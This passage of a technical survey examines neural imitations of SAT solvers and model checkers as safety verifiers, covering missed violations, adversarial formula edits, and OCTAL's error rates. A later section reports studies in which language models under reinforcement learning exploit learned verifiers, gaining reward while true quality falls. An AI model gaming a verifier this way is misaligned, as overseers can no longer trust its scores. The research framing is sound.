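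Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running it for 26 rounds on each. A more standard network, which read the clauses as a sequence, never got above 50% accuracy, even on its training examples. The formulas are easy for MiniSat, which backtracks only about ten times on each.

### The results as a safety check

NeuroSAT classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly. The test set was half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable, and the two halves came out very differently:

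| | NeuroSAT answers "unsat" | NeuroSAT answers "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| **100 unsatisfiable formulas** | 96 correct | 4 false alarms |
| **100 satisfiable formulas** | 27 missed violations | 73 correct |

If each satisfiable formula encoded a bug, NeuroSAT would pass 27 of every 100 buggy systems as safe. Of the 123 "unsat" answers in the table, 27 (22%) are wrong. That share would be lower if bugs were rarer. If 1% of systems had a bug, an "unsat" answer would reduce the chance of a bug to about 0.3%. This is useful for deciding which systems to examine first, but it is far from soundness.

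The "sat" answers are much more trustworthy, because a user can usually check them. When NeuroSAT answers "sat", the literals' states nearly always form two clusters, one for the literals that are true in a solution and one for those that are false. Selsam and colleagues don't know in advance which cluster is which, so they try both possibilities. This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, almost as many as the 73% that NeuroSAT classified correctly.

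The votes may explain why most of NeuroSAT's errors are satisfiable formulas labelled "unsat". At the start of a run, nearly all literals vote "unsat" with low confidence. On a satisfiable formula that NeuroSAT gets right, a few literals then begin to vote "sat", and suddenly all of them do so with high confidence. On every other formula, the literals keep voting "unsat" with low confidence for as long as the network runs, so NeuroSAT never becomes highly confident that a formula is unsatisfiable.

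Selsam and colleagues conclude that the network searches for a solution and answers "sat" only once it has found one. "Unsat" is its default answer and means only that it has not found a solution so far. The low confidence is about right, because a formula from the test set still has a 22% chance of being satisfiable when the network has found no solution. A conventional verifier would return "unknown" in this case. If NeuroSAT did the same and a checker tested its assignments, its answers would be sound, but it could never show that a system is safe.

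### NeuroUNSAT

The same design can learn to give confident "unsat" answers if the unsatisfiable training formulas contain small contradictions for it to find. Selsam and colleagues trained a second copy, NeuroUNSAT, on 40-variable formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three contradictions, each with three to nine clauses. The smallest is the "pigeonhole" contradiction for two pigeons and one hole: pigeon A is in the hole, pigeon B is in the hole, and they aren't both in it. Each unsatisfiable formula had a satisfiable twin, in which negating one literal removed the contradiction.

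NeuroUNSAT classified 100% of the test formulas correctly, and in 98% of cases the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster. But the test formulas contained the same three contradictions as the training formulas. Selsam and colleagues don't expect it to work on other contradictions, and write that as far as they know it is "simply memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs".

A short conventional program that searched for the three contradictions would also score 100%, and it would be sound on every formula, because a formula that contains a contradiction is unsatisfiable. NeuroUNSAT's score doesn't establish that it follows this rule. Every test formula contained either a contradiction or its harmless version, so a network that answered "unsat" whenever it failed to find the harmless version would also score 100%. That network would wrongly answer "unsat" on ordinary satisfiable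 formulas, which contain neither, and so miss every violation. The votes that Selsam and colleagues inspected suggest that NeuroUNSAT does look for the contradictions themselves.

### Larger formulas and new kinds of problem

NeuroSAT accepts formulas of any size and can run for more rounds than it did in training. A 200-variable formula has 2¹⁶⁰ times as many possible assignments as the largest formulas it was trained on. After the usual 26 rounds, NeuroSAT's states yielded a satisfying assignment for fewer than 10% of the satisfiable 200-variable formulas. Running it for four times as many rounds raised this to 25%. The other 75% also had solutions, but NeuroSAT hadn't found them.

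Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT on problems with a different structure from those it was trained on. They generated small random graphs, with ten nodes and 17 connections on average, and asked four kinds of question about them, such as whether three colours are enough to give connected nodes different colours. Translating the questions into SAT gave 7,200 formulas, of which 4,888 were satisfiable. NeuroSAT solved 85% of the satisfiable ones when run for 512 rounds. Survey propagation, a message-passing method that physicists designed by hand, solved none of them on its own.

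This is good evidence that the network learned a search procedure, since patterns memorised from random formulas would be unlikely to produce valid colourings. But the graphs were tiny. A ten-node graph has only 120 groups of three nodes, so a simple program can look for a clique of three (three nodes that are all connected) by trying every group. The network also failed to solve 15% of the satisfiable formulas, more than 700.

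*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how such networks search. In the paper's networks, the variables' states start at random and gradually separate into a "true" cluster and a "false" cluster, while the number of violated clauses falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The paper compares this to continuous relaxation, a conventional technique that replaces true and false with points in a continuous space, moves the points to satisfy as many clauses as possible, and rounds them to true or false at the end. Each improvement depends mainly on nearby clauses, which would explain why the procedure also works on formulas of other sizes.

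They also found that extra computation helps. Running the network for up to 125 rounds, from five different random starting points, raised its accuracy on 40-variable formulas from 84% to 93%. Training on larger formulas helped too:

| Variables in each test formula | Satisfiable formulas solved after training on up to 40 variables | Satisfiable formulas solved after training on up to 100 variables |
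|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 36.5% |

(The network trained on up to 100 variables did better at 200 variables than at 100, which is odd, and Mojžíšek and colleagues don't explain it.)

For finding solutions, the table supports the view that these networks have learned a general method, and that more computation and larger training formulas will keep extending its reach. But a method that gradually reduces the number of violated clauses cannot establish that a formula is unsatisfiable. Mojžíšek and colleagues observed that their networks can get stuck, and that different starting points can lead to different final assignments. If a clause is still violated at the end, either the formula has no solution or the search has failed to find one.

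The reported numbers of violated clauses are similar for unsatisfiable formulas and for satisfiable ones the network failed to solve. One version of the network, tested on 40-variable formulas, finished with an average of 1.5 violated clauses when the formula was unsatisfiable. It solved 71% of the satisfiable formulas and averaged 0.48 violated clauses across all of them, solved and unsolved, which is about 1.7 per unsolved formula. The number of violated clauses therefore gives a user very little help in telling a safe system from a missed bug.

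The share of clauses that a network satisfies is a poor measure of whether its verdicts are correct. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) reports that a network trained on easy formulas with three literals per clause still satisfies considerably more clauses than random assignment on harder ones, and improves with more training data. But a random assignment already satisfies seven-eighths of such clauses on average, and an assignment that violates even one clause is not a solution.

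Overall accuracy can also be misleading. Mojžíšek and colleagues count a formula as "unsat" whenever the network fails to solve it, so every unsatisfiable formula automatically counts as correct. The network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables has a reported accuracy of 51.5% on 400-variable formulas, but a program that always answered "unsat" would score 50%. If each satisfiable formula represented a bug, this network would miss 97 of every 100 bugs.

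### QuerySAT

A solver's verdicts aren't necessary for training a network to find solutions. Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver*, introduced QuerySAT, which learns from the clauses themselves. It gives each variable a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and a formula then measures how nearly each clause is satisfied. For the clause (x or not y), the measure is

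V = 1 − (1 − x) · y.

If x = 0.8 and y = 0.6, V is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. If x is 1 or y is 0, V is 1 and the clause is satisfied. The training penalty for a formula is the sum of −log V over all its clauses, which is zero only when every clause is satisfied.

The calculation needs no labels, so QuerySAT can also use it after training. In each step, the network proposes values for the variables. It then receives V for every clause and the direction in which to change the values, and uses both to make its next proposal. It stops when it finds a satisfying assignment.

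Ozolins and colleagues trained QuerySAT with 32 steps per formula, on satisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and three literals per clause. On test formulas with up to 405 variables, it solved 62% with 32 steps, 88% with 512 and 93% with 4,096. A network derived from NeuroSAT, which they trained with the same penalty, solved 58% with 4,096 steps.

QuerySAT is trained without a verifier, so it is not a learned copy in the sense used here. It also cannot answer "unsat", and Ozolins and colleagues note that it runs indefinitely on unsatisfiable formulas. It is still an important comparison because it indicates how much a network's ability to find solutions depends on imitating a solver.

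### Neural and conventional search on hard random formulas

Until recently, researchers tested neural solvers on different and often easy collections of formulas, so their results were hard to compare. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test using random formulas whose difficulty can be controlled by varying the number of variables, N, and the number of clauses per variable, α. More clauses leave fewer solutions, and as α passes a threshold, very large random formulas change abruptly from nearly all satisfiable to nearly all unsatisfiable. The threshold is 4.267 for formulas with three literals per clause (3-SAT) and 9.931 for those with four (4-SAT).

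The benchmark covers α from 3 to 5 for 3-SAT and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. The training set has 168,000 formulas for 3-SAT and 84,000 for 4-SAT, each with between 16 and 256 variables. A separate test set contains larger formulas, with 512 to 16,384 variables. Skenderi and colleagues let the networks run for 2N rounds because a small, fixed number of rounds had made them much worse on large formulas.

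They compared NeuroSAT and QuerySAT with conventional search methods. The best conventional method was Focused Metropolis Search, which starts from a random assignment, picks a violated clause at random, and considers flipping one of its variables. It makes the flip if this doesn't increase the number of violated clauses. Otherwise, it makes the flip with a probability that gets smaller as the increase gets larger. Simulated annealing is similar, but it picks variables from the whole formula and becomes less likely over time to accept flips that increase the number of violated clauses.

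| Satisfiable formulas solved | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables | 4-SAT, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 71.1% | 47.5% | 15.3% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 95.3% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 99.8% | 95.2% | 98.6% |

The percentages slightly overstate every method's success rate, because Skenderi and colleagues count a formula as satisfiable only if at least one of their programs found a solution. They therefore exclude any satisfiable formula that none of the programs solved. This may be why Focused Metropolis Search appears to do better on the larger 4-SAT formulas than on the smaller ones.

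The conventional method was also faster, although speed is the main reason to want a learned copy. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, Focused Metropolis Search took 1.8 seconds on average, NeuroSAT 15 seconds and QuerySAT 134 seconds. All three ran on CPUs, and GPUs would have sped up the networks. But the networks also had to be trained first, which took about half an hour for each pass through the 3-SAT examples.

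Skenderi and colleagues estimated an algorithmic threshold for each method, the value of α below which it solves nearly every very large formula and above which it solves almost none. For 3-SAT, the thresholds were about 3.8 for NeuroSAT, 4.1 for QuerySAT and 4.2 for Focused Metropolis Search, all fairly close to the limit of 4.267. For 4-SAT, where the limit is 9.931, the thresholds were at most about 8.1 for NeuroSAT, 9.1 for QuerySAT and 9.8 for Focused Metropolis Search.

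Nearly all large random 4-SAT formulas with nine clauses per variable are satisfiable, but NeuroSAT would solve almost none of them. If users took each failure as "unsat", they would miss a violation nearly every time. A developer who had tested the network only on small 3-SAT formulas, as many earlier researchers did, would have had little warning.

### Training on a solver's answers

The version of NeuroSAT in the table was trained with the same clause-based penalty as QuerySAT. Skenderi and colleagues also trained a version on solver labels, but left it out of the main comparison because it did much worse. Each label was a complete satisfying assignment from the conventional solver CaDiCaL, and the network had to reproduce the value of every variable, whereas the original NeuroSAT was trained on single-bit labels.

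The result was probably poor because a satisfiable formula can have many solutions, but the solver supplies only one. Training therefore penalises the network for moving towards a different valid solution. To address this, Mojžíšek and colleagues labelled each formula with the solution closest to the network's current output. This raised the share of 100-variable 3-SAT formulas that the network solved from 26% to 48%.

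Training on solver labels sometimes works better than training on the clauses. Mojžíšek and colleagues found that, on 40-variable formulas from NeuroSAT's pair generator, one design solved 69% after training on fixed solver assignments and 52% after training on the clauses. Another design did slightly better with the clauses. The training formulas had a median of only seven solutions, so choosing one arbitrarily as the label probably did less harm than on the benchmark of Skenderi and colleagues, where many formulas have relatively few clauses and therefore a great many solutions.

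Which kind of training helps a network find more solutions matters little for soundness. Clause-based training makes a network better at finding bugs, but on unsatisfiable formulas it only teaches the network to violate as few clauses as possible.

### Unsolved formulas and wrong verdicts

Failing to find a solution is different from declaring that none exists. Focused Metropolis Search, like QuerySAT, can't prove a formula unsatisfiable. When it runs out of time, it returns the best assignment it has found, and a user can count the clauses it leaves unsatisfied. This failure becomes a missed violation only if someone interprets it as "unsat", whereas NeuroSAT automatically outputs "unsat" when it fails to find a solution.

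Networks can also make the opposite mistake. Skenderi and colleagues note that some earlier networks, trained to decide whether a given number of colours is enough for a graph, answered "yes" for graphs that need more. In a safety check, this would be a false alarm. To avoid such contradictions, they score every method only on the assignments it finds. Their benchmark therefore measures how well networks find bugs and does not score "unsat" verdicts.

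*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, October 2026) reports the strongest neural result on it so far. Their network also learns from the clauses, and has about 65,000 adjustable weights, compared with 430,000 in NeuroSAT. As it runs, it fixes some variables as true or false and continues with the remaining problem, restarting if it reaches a contradiction. It solved 95.6% of the satisfiable 3-SAT formulas and 72.9% of the 4-SAT ones, more than QuerySAT but fewer than Focused Metropolis Search.

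This network checks each assignment against every clause before returning it, so its "sat" answers are always correct. This reliability comes from the check, which would work equally well on assignments from any other source. The network fails only by timing out, which leaves the user with no verdict.

Larger formulas remain difficult even for this design. Salvatori and colleagues also used *G4SATBench* (2023), an earlier collection of artificial formulas for comparing graph neural networks. They trained on satisfiable formulas with 40 to 200 variables and tested on ones with 200 to 400. On formulas from NeuroSAT's generator, their network solved 72.5% at the training sizes and 12.3% at the larger ones, compared with 37.3% and 5.2% for NeuroSAT. A variant that made 64 attempts and chose among them by a learned confidence score solved 26.7% of the larger formulas.

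### Industrial formulas

All the formulas so far were random or came from small random graphs, while people mostly want to verify chips and programs. In this group of experiments, the test of a trained network closest to an industrial one is a code-breaking problem that Ozolins and colleagues adapted from a 2019 solver competition. The task is to recover part of a message from its hash, a scrambled value computed from the message with a simplified version of the SHA-1 algorithm. In the competition, up to 160 bits of the message had to be recovered, and they reduced this to between 2 and 20.

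Even after training on formulas of this kind, QuerySAT solved only 47%, and increasing the steps from 512 to 4,096 made no difference. The conventional solver Glucose solved the task in almost no time because it could exploit the formulas' structure, but it struggled on random 3-SAT. A network therefore has a relatively good chance of competing with this kind of solver on random formulas, and success there may not carry over to engineering problems.

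Peltonen and Wattenhofer, whose study of competition formulas used no trained networks, describe end-to-end neural solvers as "mostly of methodological interest" and not yet practical for large formulas. They say it is hard to train on industrial formulas because generators that can produce realistic examples in large numbers are lacking and because many of the formulas are very large. Competition formulas can have up to 50 million variables, whereas the largest formulas for which Skenderi and colleagues report neural scores have 1,024.

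## Small changes to a formula that make a learned solver err

Testing a network on random formulas measures how often it errs when nobody is trying to make it err. If it is wrong on one formula in a thousand, random draws will rarely turn up an error. But a person who wants a particular buggy design to pass can search for a version of it that the network wrongly accepts, and so can a program that keeps adjusting designs until the network accepts one. The risk then depends on whether such errors exist near the formulas that matter and how much searching it takes to find them.

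Finding a learned solver's errors also requires knowing the right answer for each edited formula. Changing one literal can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, as in NeuroSAT's training pairs, so the learned solver may be right to change its answer. Running a conventional solver on every edited formula would give the right answers, but slowly. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoided this step in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* by allowing only edits that provably leave the right answer unchanged.

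### Three edits that keep the label

The formula (x or not y or not z) and (y or z) has a known solution: x true, y false, z true. This solution makes x and "not y" true in the first clause and z true in the second. An editor who knows the solution can add or delete any literals without making the formula unsatisfiable, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. For example, deleting x from the first clause leaves (not y or not z) and (y or z). The old solution still works, although only four of the eight possible assignments now satisfy the formula, down from five.

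For an unsatisfiable formula, take (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y). Two kinds of edit are safe here, and each can cause only one kind of error:

| Edit | Example | Why the label stays the same | Error if the network gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete literals in a sat formula | (x or not y or not z) becomes (not y or not z) | The known solution still satisfies every clause | Missed violation |
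| Delete literals from an unsat formula | (x or y) becomes (x) | A shorter clause is harder to satisfy | False alarm |
| Add clauses to an unsat formula | Add (z or w) | The old contradiction is still there | False alarm |

### NeuroSAT's accuracy on edited formulas

Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables, then used its weights to choose the edits. In NeuroSAT's input graph, a literal is either linked to a clause (1) or not (0). The attack temporarily allows values in between, calculates how a small change to each value would affect the network's error, and adjusts the values to increase that error. After up to 500 steps, it treats the values as probabilities, draws 20 edited formulas, and keeps the one that produces the largest error. The attack could change up to 5% of the literals or add 25% more clauses.

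| NeuroSAT's accuracy | 10–40 variables | 50–100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| Random edits | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| Chosen edits | 50.0% | 39.4% |

Always answering "unsat" would score 50%.

Most of the new errors are missed violations. The edits reduced accuracy on satisfiable formulas from 79% to below 20%, and a single step of the attack reduced it to 26%. If used as a safety check, NeuroSAT would pass more than 80 of every 100 buggy systems, compared with 21 before the edits. Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting literals from them caused a false alarm in about 30% of cases.

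Much smaller edits also caused errors. Changing 0.2% of the literals, about two out of a thousand in a 40-variable formula, was enough to make NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas. One published example has only four variables, so a person could check all 16 assignments by hand. NeuroSAT's confidence that this formula was satisfiable fell from 100% to 0.59%.

Random edits, by contrast, had almost no effect. Finding a random edit as damaging as the attack's took an average of 1,257 attempts when the attack could change 1% of a satisfiable formula's literals, and 9,532 when it could change 5%. A developer who tried a few random edits per formula would therefore have concluded that NeuroSAT was stable.

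The edits don't make the formulas hard in general. The conventional solvers MiniSat and Glucose solved the edited unsatisfiable formulas faster than the originals. On the satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about as long after the edits as before, and MiniSat took about 40% longer but still finished in well under a millisecond.

Missed violations are so easy to cause probably because NeuroSAT answers "unsat" by default, so an attacker only has to disrupt its search for a solution. On an original satisfiable formula, it typically settles on its answer after about 15 rounds, but on an edited one it almost never reaches "sat". Geisler and colleagues also suspect that the training formulas cover only an easier part of SAT, as Yehuda and colleagues' theorem would suggest, or that the network isn't expressive enough.

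They point out that a real attacker may not have the weights, which gives the defender an advantage. That advantage may not be large, because the random attempts needed only the network's output. Someone who could submit formulas and see the network's confidence could find equally damaging edits in several thousand quick queries.

A more important limitation for verification is that the attack edits formulas rather than the systems they describe. The clauses that encode a chip follow a rigid pattern, so deleting a literal may leave a formula that describes no possible chip. The experiment therefore doesn't show how easily a designer could hide a bug in a real system.

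### Training on edited formulas

A common defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training set. Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for ten more passes with 5% of the formulas edited. They limited the edits to satisfiable formulas to 1% of the literals, because heavier edits made the network worse. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0% on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and from 39.4% to 44.4% on those with 50 to 100. Accuracy on unedited formulas also rose slightly, from 89.1% to 89.6% on the smaller ones. Adding 10% more ordinary formulas instead did not improve accuracy under attack. Adversarial training helps, but the network still fails on 46% of the smaller formulas under attack.

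In image recognition, making a network more robust often makes it less accurate. Geisler and colleagues argue that this need not happen for SAT, because every edited formula has a definite, known answer, whereas a large enough change to a picture can make its correct label unclear. A solver that is right on every formula is therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. This is correct, but Karp and Lipton's theorem makes it doubtful that a network can be right on every large formula. If a network has to err on some formulas, making it more robust may still make it less accurate.

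Knowing the labels in advance also makes ordinary training data much faster to produce. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* describes a generator that plants a solution or a contradiction in each formula. At 250 variables, it produces a labelled pair in about 9 milliseconds, compared with four seconds when a solver supplies the labels. But if the clauses have three literals, every unsatisfiable formula it generates contains the same kind of contradiction, made of eight clauses on three variables. As with NeuroUNSAT, a network could score well by recognising only that pattern.

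### Later tests on other networks

Recent studies have found similar weaknesses in other learned solvers. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) examines networks that search for good compromises between several objectives. Ordinary disturbances did them little harm, but both the networks and conventional methods produced much worse solutions on deliberately chosen problems.

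Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, tested a neural network that imitates an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes of a graph. The tree leaves out a link exactly when that link has the largest weight on some loop. Attaching a second graph by a single link creates no new loop through the original links, so the right answer for each of them stays the same.

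The network was trained on 16-node graphs and tested on 64-node graphs. Attaching another 64-node graph to one it had solved perfectly changed at least one of its answers in 53% to 66% of cases, even though the attachments weren't chosen to cause errors. The rate was similar when the second graph was added without being connected to the first, so its presence alone was enough to change the network's answers.

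Dong and Qin then trained the network to keep its answers when such material was attached. On 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments, the share of cases with a wrongly changed answer fell from 2.9% to between 0.5% and 2.0%, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. But when an attachment *did* change the right answer, the network reacted in only 66% to 79% of cases, down from 98% before the training. A test that instead changed the weight of a link inside the original graph did not detect this loss. A learned verifier trained in the same way might keep its answer after harmless edits to a safe system, but also after an edit that introduces a bug.

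The task doesn't require this compromise. When Dong and Qin split each graph into parts that share no loops and ran the conventionally trained network on each part separately, all the observed errors disappeared and the network stayed as responsive. This supports Geisler and colleagues' argument, although the stability came from a theorem about spanning trees rather than from training.

Language models are also sensitive to how a problem is presented. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested seven open models on formulas with two-literal clauses. Reordering the clauses changed accuracy, and rewriting them as short stories lowered it by about 25 percentage points. Unlike NeuroSAT, Llama-3.3-70B tended to call unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, answering "sat" for 88.3% of them. All seven models date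 from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

### Optimising designs against a learned copy

Errors can also accumulate without an attacker. Suppose a program generates 10,000 designs, of which ten are safe, and a neural copy of a verifier clears every safe design but misses one violation in a thousand. The copy will clear ten safe designs and about ten unsafe ones. If the program then repeatedly generates more designs like the cleared ones, it can end up producing mostly unsafe designs that the copy clears.

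Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured this effect in a small experiment. The task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs. A program's true score, found by running it, was the fraction of eight examples it got right. The learned copy was a simple statistical model based only on which operations a program contained, and it was trained on the true scores of 1,000 random programs. They generated N candidates and kept the one with the highest score. When they selected by running the programs, the average true score rose from 0.08 at N = 1 to 0.83 at N = 2,048. When they selected by the copy's score, the true score peaked at around N = 512 and then fell to 0.10, while the copy's score kept rising.

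Random errors alone wouldn't cause such a fall. If the true score G and the copy's score P follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ, the expected true score of the selected candidate is

E[G] = ρ · E[highest of N values of P].

With ρ = 0.5, selecting candidates by the copy's score achieves half the possible gain, but adding more candidates still helps. If the true score declines as candidates are added, the copy's errors are concentrated among the candidates it scores highest, which are the ones selected. In a second experiment with about ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling, so collapse isn't inevitable.

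More evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based and learned verifiers of mathematical answers. The rules were nearly sound, since more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but clearly incomplete, since they rejected about 14% of correct answers. Further training made one learned verifier more accurate on a fixed test set. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning against this verifier, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the true scores, as estimated by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. This didn't happen with the rule-based verifier or with the learned verifier's less accurate original version.

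Learned verifiers don't always fail this way. Another verifier in the same study, which gave verdicts without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the estimated true score throughout. Combining the rules with the less accurate original version also produced a model that was better at mathematics than using the rules alone, with an average accuracy of 57.3% rather than 55.0%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found a strong learned verifier most useful where rules have difficulty checking the answers.

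A verifier's error rate on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends more on whether the model in training can find and reproduce an error than on how common the error is. In one study it cites, a model reached 76% accuracy with correct rewards and still reached 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. In another, learning to trigger one kind of wrong approval reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and a Llama model collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed.

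The direction of the errors matters too. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small language model to explain access-control decisions, a task for which a program can compute the exact quality of each explanation. Training on the exact score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87. With a simplified checker that erred towards approval, the reported score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The damage varied in size but occurred in all ten repetitions. Using a language model as the judge did no harm, because its errors mostly left better explanations ranked above worse ones. When a verifier wrongly approves something, it misses a violation, so optimisation exploits the same errors that break soundness.

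Even a formal verifier doesn't remove the problem entirely, because it checks only the property it is given. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used the verifier Dafny to supply rewards and found signs of over-optimisation late in training, when higher rewards meant more success at passing verification but not necessarily at the original task. A learned copy of the verifier adds its own errors to any mistakes in the specification.

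Optimisation also invalidates earlier measurements of a copy's reliability. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a verifier comes to overestimate improvement and that its original calibration stops holding. A new test has to use the designs that the optimisation produces, with correct labels from another source. Reddy and Karmakar used such labels to retrain a copy during reinforcement learning. With a fixed copy, the true reward fell by 90%. When they kept retraining the copy on new results from running 10% of the programs, the true reward ended about six times as high as with the fixed copy.

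## Copies of model checkers and their statistical guarantees

SAT solvers work on formulas, but engineers usually want to know about a system, such as whether a controller can ever reach a dangerous state. Model checkers determine this directly, and researchers have trained neural networks to copy them too. Some of these copies come with a statistical guarantee, which is an upper limit, derived from random tests, on how often the copy errs. This guarantee is much weaker than soundness, but it shows more precisely than an accuracy figure how far to trust the copy.

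### A graph network for temporal logic

Mukherjee and Yin's network, OCTAL, checks systems against specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing runs that never end. Its operators include G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). If a means "the first light is green" and b means "the second light is green", then "never both green" is written G(!a | !b), where ! means "not" and | means "or".

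The system is a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts an endless run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. A conventional model checker combines it with a second automaton built from the specification's negation and looks for a run that both accept. If no such run exists, the specification holds. For a specification formula of length n, the second automaton alone can have around 2ⁿ states.

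OCTAL avoids both the second automaton and the combination:

1. It turns the system into a graph with a node for each state and each transition, and links each transition to the states at its two ends.
2. It turns the specification into a tree. For the traffic lights, G is at the top, "or" is below it, and !a and !b are the leaves.
3. It links each leaf to every transition whose label contains the same variable, negated or not.
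4. A graph neural network passes messages through the joined graph in three layers, averages the results over all nodes, and outputs 1 ("holds") or 0 ("violated").

The joined graph is roughly as large as the sum of its two parts, rather than their product. Joining them clearly helps, since OCTAL scored 78% and 89% on its two main test sets, while a network that processed the system and the specification separately scored 61% and 68%. A network that did not use the links did no better than guessing.

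With three layers, a node in OCTAL's graph receives messages from at most three links away, and the path to a violation can be much longer. OCTAL therefore can't follow a run step by step as a model checker does, and has to classify the system from local patterns and their average.

### OCTAL's errors

For these tests, Mukherjee and Yin generated a synthetic set of LTL formulas at random, took 900 more from the 2019 RERS model-checking competition, and converted the formulas into automata. They paired each specification with four systems, none of which came from real software. One system was equivalent to the specification, one was stricter (it satisfied the specification but allowed fewer runs), and two violated it. The synthetic systems had at most 95 states and the competition systems at most 21. OCTAL trained only on synthetic examples.

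Mukherjee and Yin report precision, the share of "holds" verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of satisfying systems that receive a "holds" verdict. Precision was 85% on the synthetic set and 90% on the competition set, and recall was 68% and 89%. Because half of the systems violate their specifications, we can also calculate the rate of missed violations. For every 100 satisfying and 100 violating synthetic systems, OCTAL gives a "holds" verdict to 67.5 of the satisfying ones. These are 85.4% of its "holds" verdicts, so it gives about 79.1 in total, and the other 11.6 are missed violations.

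| | Synthetic set: "holds" | Synthetic set: "violated" | Competition set: "holds" | Competition set: "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 systems that satisfy the specification** | 67.5 | 32.5 false alarms | 89.4 | 10.6 false alarms |
| **100 systems that violate it** | 11.6 missed violations | 88.4 | 10.3 missed violations | 89.7 |

The precision figures apply only when half of the systems are faulty. Early in a project, far more might be. If 900 of 1,000 systems violated the property, OCTAL would pass about 104 of them and about 68 of the 100 good ones, so only 39% of its "holds" verdicts would be right. With the competition set's error rates, 49% would be right. If only 1% of the systems were faulty, 99.8% of the "holds" verdicts would be right, but mainly because nearly all the systems were good, and OCTAL would still pass 11.6% of the faulty ones.

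Mukherjee and Yin found that all of OCTAL's false alarms on synthetic systems were for systems stricter than their specification. Stricter systems make up half of the satisfying ones, so OCTAL cleared only about 35% of them, while it cleared all the equivalent ones. OCTAL may partly detect whether a system resembles its specification, since the equivalent systems were produced from the specification itself. In practice, a specification such as "never both green" describes a small part of what a controller does, so almost every correct system is stricter than its specification.

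Moderately larger inputs hurt OCTAL less than they hurt NeuroSAT. Mukherjee and Yin trained OCTAL on the competition systems and tested it on the synthetic ones, which have up to four times as many states. Its accuracy was 75%, compared with 78% after training on synthetic systems.

The method isn't limited to 95 states. *A GNN Based Approach to LTL Model Checking* (Mukherjee and Rompf, 2021) used systems with up to 3,756 states for a forerunner of OCTAL. An earlier version of OCTAL itself, which Mukherjee and Yin developed with two colleagues, achieved about 90% precision and recall on test sets that included systems with up to 2,234 states. These systems are still small compared with the ones that make conventional model checking difficult, which have billions of states.

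### How much time OCTAL saves

OCTAL's network took 3.3 seconds on the synthetic set, while the conventional tools LTL3BA and Spot took 1,154 and 171 seconds respectively. But building the joined graphs took another 100 seconds. With this included, OCTAL was 11 times faster than LTL3BA but only 1.7 times faster than Spot. On the competition set, it was about twice as fast as LTL3BA and 1.6 times as fast as Spot. Mukherjee and Yin had not optimised the graph building, so OCTAL's advantage could grow.

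OCTAL "is not intended to replace traditional model checkers," according to its paper, which suggests using it for quick checks early in development, perhaps with a conventional tool examining the candidates it selects. To restore soundness, that tool would have to examine every system that OCTAL passes, which is about 40% of the synthetic set. If Spot takes the same time on each system, checking them would take about 68 seconds. Adding OCTAL's 104 seconds brings the total to about 172 seconds, no faster than running Spot on everything.

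The synthetic set also contains only specifications that LTL3BA could process within two minutes, so the results don't show how accurate OCTAL is when conventional tools run out of time. *Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* (2025) is a later example of research on such networks.

### Classifiers for a single machine

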